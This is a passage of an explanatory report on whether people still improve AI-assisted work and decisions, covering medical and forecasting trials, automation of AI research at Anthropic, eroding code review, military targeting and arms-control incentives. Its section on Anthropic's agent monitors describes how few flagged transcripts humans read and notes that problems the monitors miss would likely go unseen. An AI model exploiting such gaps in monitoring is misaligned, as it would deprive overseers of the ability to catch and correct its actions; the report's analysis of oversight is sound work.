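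Trials with doctors show a similar gap between augmentation and synergy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor did. Both approaches helped doctors, but collaboration did not clearly beat the AI alone.

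Doctors can still gain a lot from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that, in role-played consultations, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 75 per cent of the time with AI and 65 per cent without. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent among 46 physicians, whose helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones nearly five to one. These results are good reasons for a doctor to use AI, but a hospital deciding whether it needs the doctor would also have to know how the AI did alone.

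### Two radiologists or one with AI

The Swedish mammography trial is a strong contrary case, because it tested a partnership between radiologists and AI on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI, as is standard. In the other, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them spot cancers.

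Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The radiologists with AI also had fewer mammograms to read.

This trial is better evidence for using AI with radiologists than any of the laboratory studies. But it had no arm with AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone. AI also replaced some human work inside the partnership, since many examinations that would have had two human readers had only one.

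*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. The AI caught 54.1 per cent of cancers and the reader 43.7 per cent, counting those that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. The AI correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2 per cent. This suggests that AI alone can find more cancers than one radiologist, but it doesn't show whether AI alone can match a radiologist working with AI.

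When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, they had to adjust its threshold for raising an alarm because the new images differed from the old ones. A person may therefore still be useful for noticing that an AI no longer suits the conditions it works in, even if they add little to its reading of a single image. An English trial of AI-aided screening that began in November 2026 will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

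### How quickly a human lead can close

People keep a clear advantage in a team for only as long as they are the stronger partner, and that can change within a year. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in points per question:

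| Period | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest gap is small enough to be due to chance. The professionals' lead grew over the first four periods, so anyone extrapolating from those would have expected them to stay well ahead. The forecaster Robert de Neufville also misjudged the pace. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people, and he now thinks they are close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, which may bias him, but the Metaculus results support his current view.

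The four best individual forecasters in the summer comparison were all human. Metaculus did not test people and bots working together, which could help most when the two are about equally good. For example, suppose a person and an AI each typically miss by 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The average of their two forecasts would typically miss by only 8.7 points.

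If the AI improves until it typically misses by 5 points, and the correlation stays the same, the average of the two forecasts misses by 6.6 points, which is worse than the AI alone. No other weighting beats the AI alone either, because the person's forecast deserves some weight only if the correlation is below the AI's typical error divided by the person's. That ratio is now 5/10, or 0.5, and the correlation is not below it.

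In a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, people no longer seem to improve the joint result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that combining the best human expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, brought no improvement, nor did any other pairing of a person and a model. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so a person who could question the model while it worked might have done better. Still, a firm that kept its human forecasters for their accuracy in mid-2025 would have needed another reason to keep most of them by summer 2026.

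## Whether people are leaving decisions at work

People can lose a decision at work when their employer stops asking them to make or approve it, or when they are still asked but their answer makes less and less difference. A company's approval records will show the first change, but often not the second. Both are easiest to study in software and AI development, where agents have taken on much of the work in less than two years.

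### What Claude leads at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put the figure for September at over 90 per cent.

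Someone who no longer writes code may still decide what the code should do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and extracted about 15,000 tasks, which it grouped into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

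The ratings use a scale from 0 to 5 that comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At levels 0 to 2, AI does nothing or only assists. The higher levels are:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the parts together | Roughly 65% |
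| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | None |

When Claude "leads" a task, a person still approves the result. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent therefore shows that people have handed over much more of the execution, but not that they have stopped making the final decision.

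The estimate is also uncertain. Anthropic's own models did both the investigating and the rating, and Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely somebody was directing the work, which may be hard to tell from old messages. A share of the work also doesn't show which tasks matter most. For example, choosing what to train next may take a laboratory little time but determine how it spends the rest of its time.

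### Fifty transcripts a week

A person who approves a finished task has usually not approved the steps that led to it. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026. An automated monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month.

A second system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Software selects the 50 or so with the highest priority for a human reviewer, so people read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

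People at Anthropic are thus involved in whole tasks but mostly not in individual actions. That may be a sensible use of their time, since nobody could read a billion actions. But the reviewers would probably miss any problem the monitors miss, because they see only what the monitors rank highly.

### The choices people still make

Anthropic reports that its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem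 and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64 per cent. This suggests that the models' judgement is improving. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

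OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise states that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handle 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A laboratory could hardly remove its engineers from complex inference coding today, even if it left the checks to agents.

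### Where people set the pace

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, according to the securities filing, it was more than 45 times as much. METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks only about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with 80 per cent of that acceleration.

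These figures are uncertain too. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even at the top of the range, progress has sped up far less than coding.

Part of the gap exists because lines of code overstate productivity, as Anthropic itself says. Research also needs computing power, and experiments take time to run. But people account for some of the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at the company, much as human oversight limits the speed of a trading program. According to Globaia's summary of the METR findings, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers,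 and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among programmers more broadly. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

A gap of this size can arise when only coding gets faster. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster and nothing else changes, the release takes 77 hours, and the team can put out 30 per cent more releases in the same time.

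This could be good news for the human part. The 64 hours did not shrink when coding became faster, so they must contain work that AI wasn't doing. But those hours now make up 83 per cent of the job, up from 64 per cent, which is less comforting. A manager who wants the next release sooner has little left to gain from faster coding, and will try to shorten the steps that people still do.

The gap alone can't show which reading is right. It would help to know what happens when a company cuts back on a human step.

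### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached it about ten months later. By then developers were each proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and AI was writing about nine in ten of them.

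The volume of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Because the total grew so much, these falling shares conceal a rise in the amount of human reviewing. For every 100 changes before the target, the approximate numbers are:

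| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

In the same month, people at the company were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, and about nine times as many were going through without them. The company could therefore seem to be involving people more or removing them, depending on whether one counts the decisions people made or those made without them.

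The unreviewed changes did little visible harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This supports the view that people will be removed from review next, since a rival that looked only at output and reversals would see no reason to keep the old level of review. But these results don't show that human review was worthless, because reversals don't capture defects that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to change in three years. Automated reviewers may also have caught what people would have caught, and the company may have sent its riskier changes to people.

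The remaining human review seems to have had some value, since reviewers did engage with AI-written code when it reached them. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those written with AI drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion. The company dealt with the resulting queue mainly by routing work past the reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

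Public code shows the same drift less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses AI projects from 224 organizations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. This difference disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how AI affects review.

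The analysis uses the term "fleet operators" for a group of contributors with stronger signs of automation. The share of their changes that someone else reviewed fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Some of these people have evidently always worked with little supervision, but they now have even less.

### Approval without influence

At the company that doubled its output, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, but the number they approved without comment doubled. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked at it. It is impossible to tell which from the company's data, although a reviewer with twice as many changes and the same working day has less time for each one.

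One would expect this from the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The position paper argues about how agents are designed and does not measure how often people stop paying attention. An agent that asked only about steps that are costly or hard to undo might leave people with fewer decisions but more say in them.

A company could measure its reviewers' influence fairly cheaply by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch, or by recording how often a refusal changes the outcome. Missing most of the planted errors would show that the reviewers aren't checking effectively. A refusal rate near zero wouldn't be enough to show this, since the work may have deserved approval.

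People do not always defer to machines. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, participants often kept to their own judgement even when the AI was right, but they had formed that judgement before seeing the AI's answer and had no queue of decisions to get through. An approver who sees the AI's answer first and has forty more to review is in a much weaker position to disagree.

Outside software, the evidence is mostly about what jobs consist of. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The working group found no consistent pattern in how this changed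 the skills that jobs required. The increase in time spent supervising also doesn't show how often workers change what the systems do.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Mitchell and colleagues also warn, as EconoTimes reports, that long periods of automation may erode the skills people need to supervise it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from radiology. Junior radiologists learn to read scans from the AI's annotations, while their seniors get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. The AI then learns from cases in which radiologists confirmed its suggestions. Each side increasingly reflects the other, and the hospital loses the independent opinion it was paying the radiologist for. This is the loss that matters most for an alliance, because people trained by the AI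 may end up making the same mistakes it does.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have caused the drop. A drop of that size within months is still a reason to test doctors regularly without AI.

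The evidence about programmers is mainly anecdotal. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another said of days when everything broke, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." People in that position can approve a change but might struggle to say what was wrong with it, or to take the work back if the company decided it had handed over too much.

### How quickly other workplaces follow

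Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their view, even once a model can do an office's work, the office may need years to change its procedures, its contracts and its ideas about who is responsible before handing the work over.

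The software company's experience supports them. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, had many new projects and badly wanted to succeed, yet it took ten months to double its output. Hardly anything changed on the date of the announcement. The gains came as individual developers used the tools more, and were concentrated in newer code. Developers who adopted AI proposed about 44 per cent more changes to projects begun since 2022, but only about 12 per cent more to older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Most banks, hospitals and ministries are more like the older projects. In the public AI projects on GitHub, too, traceable AI writing appeared in only 17 per cent of changes by the end of the study.

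Anthropic's experience fits less well with a slow pace of change. An increase from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very quick for an organization, even if the ratings are generous. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding problems rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another Claude judged those results, and even the fix for an open-ended bug can be checked by running the program. Still, if the gap between the two kinds of task is growing in general, it doesn't seem to be growing at Anthropic.

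*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, extrapolated from these figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. For the projection to come true, tasks would have to cross the line between levels 4 and 5, where people stop approving results, and no measured task at Anthropic had done so by August 2026. A company may also choose to keep people approving results long after its models could work without that approval.

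AI companies are also unusual workplaces. Their staff build the tools they use, much of their work can be tested automatically, and they can rewrite their procedures in a week. A court or a hospital has to consider people who never agreed to take part in an experiment with AI. The speed of change at Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to how fast most employers will change, but a better guide to new firms that organize around AI from the start, as StrongDM's software team did.

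Those new firms are the main problem for the view that organizations will set a slow pace. An insurer may need ten years to change how it handles claims, but a start-up with no existing staff or procedures could offer the same policies sooner. Where customers can switch easily, the insurer's slowness protects its human decision-makers only until the customers leave. Slowness protects human decision-makers for longer where new firms need a licence, or where a body without competitors, such as a tax office, does the work.

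## Whether rivals can agree to keep people in decisions

A government can require every insurer to have people decide claims, so that no insurer can get ahead by removing people from the process. Rival states have no government above them, so an agreement between them lasts only as long as each finds it worth keeping.

### What each side gains by going first

Suppose two rival armies can either have a person approve every strike or let software strike by itself. If only one army removes people from the decision, it gains speed and an advantage. If both do, the advantages cancel out, and both face a greater risk that a mistake will start or widen a war. The values in this table are invented. The first figure in each cell is army A's result, and the second is army B's.

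| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **A removes people** | 80, 20 | 30, 30 |

If the armies choose only once, they are in the same prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI. Both remove their people and get 30, although both would get 60 if they kept them.

The result can change if the armies choose again every year. Suppose each army keeps its people until it notices that the other has removed theirs, then removes its own for good. An army that cheats gains 20 in each year it goes unnoticed. Once the other army notices, the cheater gets 30 a year instead of 60.

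Whether cheating pays depends on the army's patience, *δ*, which is the value it puts on next year's result compared with this year's. At a *δ* of 0.9, 60 points next year are worth 54 now. If *q* is the chance that the other army notices a breach within a year, mutual restraint holds when:

*δ* ≥ gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + *q* × yearly loss from retaliation)

With the values above, this is 20/(20 + 30*q*). The last column of the next table adds a 40-point penalty for an army whose breach is discovered.

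| Chance of noticing a breach within a year | Patience needed | Patience needed with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 2% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The penalty deters even an army that cares nothing for the future if breaches are discovered at least half the time, but it has almost no effect if they are discovered only once in 50 years.

An army is also less patient if it expects the rivalry to end soon. If its generals think AI will give one side an unbeatable lead within two years, they have little reason to care about the benefits of restraint in year ten. Better software also makes cheating more tempting. If the gain from cheating doubles to 40, the patience needed to keep the agreement at a 50 per cent chance of detection rises from 0.57 to 0.73. But if the software makes so many mistakes that an army does worse by relying on it, the army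 will keep its people even without an agreement.

### What an inspector would have to see

During the Cold War, inspectors could measure many of the things that treaties limited. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

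Human approval leaves no such physical trace. A single setting could determine whether a drone waits for an operator or fires by itself, and an army could change that setting the day after the inspectors left. The army's records might show an officer's name beside every strike, but an officer can approve a strike without examining it. Inspectors would need to know how long officers had to decide, what their screens showed and how often they refused. Armies have good reason to hide these details, because an enemy could use them to learn how the army picks targets and where its systems fail.

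The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed how much real human judgement can matter. In September 1983 his computers indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Procedure required him to notify his superiors of an attack, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. An officer who simply passed on the warning would also have satisfied a rule requiring a human in the process.

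Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder to verify than biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because so much biological research has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz propose research into monitoring the computing power that armies use for AI. Such monitoring might reveal the size of a system, but not whether a person approves its actions.

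Some breaches would be obvious, since fifty operators can't separately approve the actions of 5,000 drones attacking at once. But an army that gave each operator a few seconds per strike could probably pass an inspection, so the chance of noticing a breach seems closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that countries might do best to insist that their adversaries keep human control, since fully autonomous weapons would be more dangerous than enemy soldiers. The payoff table supports this, because each army does better when the other keeps people in its decisions. But each army can get this only by offering to do the same, and its rival may not be able to check that it does.

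### A thousand targets in 24 hours

War is the hardest case because delay can cost lives and opponents hide what they do. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

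That is one target every 86 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't show that human approval was nominal. If each target took one person half an hour to review, 63 people could review 1,000 targets by each working one eight-hour shift. Planners may also have examined some targets before the war. Judging the quality of the approvals would require knowing how many people took part and what they checked.

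On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

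Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ:

- Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed. Despite the title of Erfan's article, the Pentagon itself has published no such finding.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, EconoTimes writes.
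- David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.
- Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

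The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, how long they had to decide or whether they saw anything besides the system's recommendation.

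If Petraeus is right, the strike would have complied with a rule that a person must approve every attack. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right too, the rule would also have needed to require up-to-date evidence and enough staff to check it.

### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also try to keep people in military decisions by refusing to sell AI for uses that leave them out. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

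*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Hegseth had already ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. A supplier that refuses alone is in the same position as the army that keeps its people while its rival removes them, and in this case the Pentagon was also pressing every supplier to accept those terms.

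Anthropic's limits would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The court found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

When Anthropic held to its position, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

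On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Neither court decided whether a person must approve a strike, so even a win for Anthropic would not establish that requirement.

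Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough. That is a good reason for caution now, but it weakens as models improve. A lasting rule would need another basis, such as the principle that a person must answer for a killing.

### Geneva, Lima and Shenzhen

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 member states gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

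The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that humanitarian law already covered autonomous weapons. The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

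States are closer to agreeing on what the rules should say than on whether the rules should be binding. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft elements as reflecting areas of convergence. But some wording is loose. ThePrint reported that in March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". One army could take this to mean approving each target, and another to mean setting a search area before launch. Loose wording helps states agree on the text, but it also makes a breach harder to prove.

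A treaty might also not cover systems like Maven. If a person approved the strike on Minab, a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention would not have applied to that strike.

The United States and China have agreed more easily about nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use these weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but neither agreed to inspections.

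Rivals have little to gain from removing people from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack does not have to launch within minutes of a warning, and an accidental launch could destroy both countries. A country that broke an agreement to keep people in that decision would therefore gain almost nothing, and could even end up worse off.

The understanding reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and less clear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race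 has a new front* (December 2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase covers more than weapons but doesn't specify who must approve what.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week after the talks, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The word "involved" could describe either Petrov or an officer who approves a strike every few seconds.

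### Two pilots and the EU AI Act

Civilian rules have an advantage over military ones because a government can impose them on every competitor. US law requires at least two pilots on an airliner. Cabin crew and airport staff would notice a missing pilot, and an airline that broke the rule could lose its licence and, after a crash, face ruinous lawsuits.

The rule also costs airlines money but doesn't slow their flights. If a second pilot costs $200 an hour and there are 160 passengers on board, that is $1.25 per passenger per hour. Rival airlines have to pay for a second pilot too, so none gains an advantage by complaining about the rule.

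Airlines have removed people from the cockpit before. Long-distance crews once included a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots were enough for the new airliners of the time, and airlines gradually stopped using flight engineers. In 2025 the European aviation regulator considered letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise. It found that, with current cockpits, nobody could yet show this to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The question remains open for future cockpits.

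The EU AI Act covers many more situations. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it, and must stay aware that they may trust it too much. The article mostly allows them to supervise the system without approving each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions.

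Companies that break the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Most of these rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, where rivals have the most to gain by removing people from decisions.

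Inspectors will find it harder to check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act than to check a cockpit. A company can show them a stop button and a trained supervisor, but inspectors would have to watch the supervisor at work to learn whether that person is ever likely to use the button.

### Which rules are likely to last

The condition on patience helps explain why some of these rules are more secure than others. Heavy liability raises the penalty for cheating, visible breaches make that penalty more likely, and rivals gain less from cheating when delay does them little harm.

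| Rule | Who must comply | Is a breach visible? | What a violator risks | Cost of keeping people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots on an airliner | Licensed airlines | Yes | Its licence and large damages | Wages, but no delay |
| Oversight under the EU AI Act | Many companies | Partly | Fines | Varies with the use |
| Human decision to use nuclear weapons | Nine states | Hardly | A nuclear war by mistake | Little, if forces can survive an attack |
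| Human approval of every strike | Many armies | Hardly | Little so far | Possible defeat in battle |

An agreement is harder to keep with more parties, because one violation can give the others a reason to violate it too. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all comply is about 90 per cent with two parties and 60 per cent with ten. A breach by a small army might not worry a large one, so an agreement among only the few strongest powers could still be useful.

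A rule doesn't need to meet all four conditions. The nuclear commitment is almost impossible to inspect, but it can last as long as neither side wants to break it. Human approval of every strike meets none of the conditions well, and delay will become a greater disadvantage as weapons get faster. Rivals have a better chance of agreeing to keep people in rarer and slower decisions, such as whether to start a war or which kinds of target to allow, where an extra hour of human thought gives the enemy little advantage.

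## Whether people who are no longer needed would survive

If people no longer improve the results of working with AI, and rivals cannot agree to keep them involved in decisions anyway, most people may have little to offer that AI can't supply. They will still need food, land and energy. They could buy these with wages if human work still earned enough. Otherwise somebody would have to provide for them, or at least leave them enough to live on.

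### Earning a wage beside a better worker

Salib and Goldstein's tax lawyer pays an accountant for work she could do better herself, and AI might employ people for the same reason. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If that person would produce only $50 as an engineer, there are two ways to divide the work:

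| Division of the work | AI produces | Person produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as doctor, person as engineer | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI as engineer, person as doctor | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up $2 of engineering for each dollar of medicine it produces, while the person gives up only 25 cents. The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in medicine, and both sides gain if the person sees the patients.

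This works because computing power is limited and human work doesn't use it. Smith argues that building more chips would not remove the limit, since a richer society would find more valuable uses for them. He concludes that well-paid work for most people is possible but not guaranteed.

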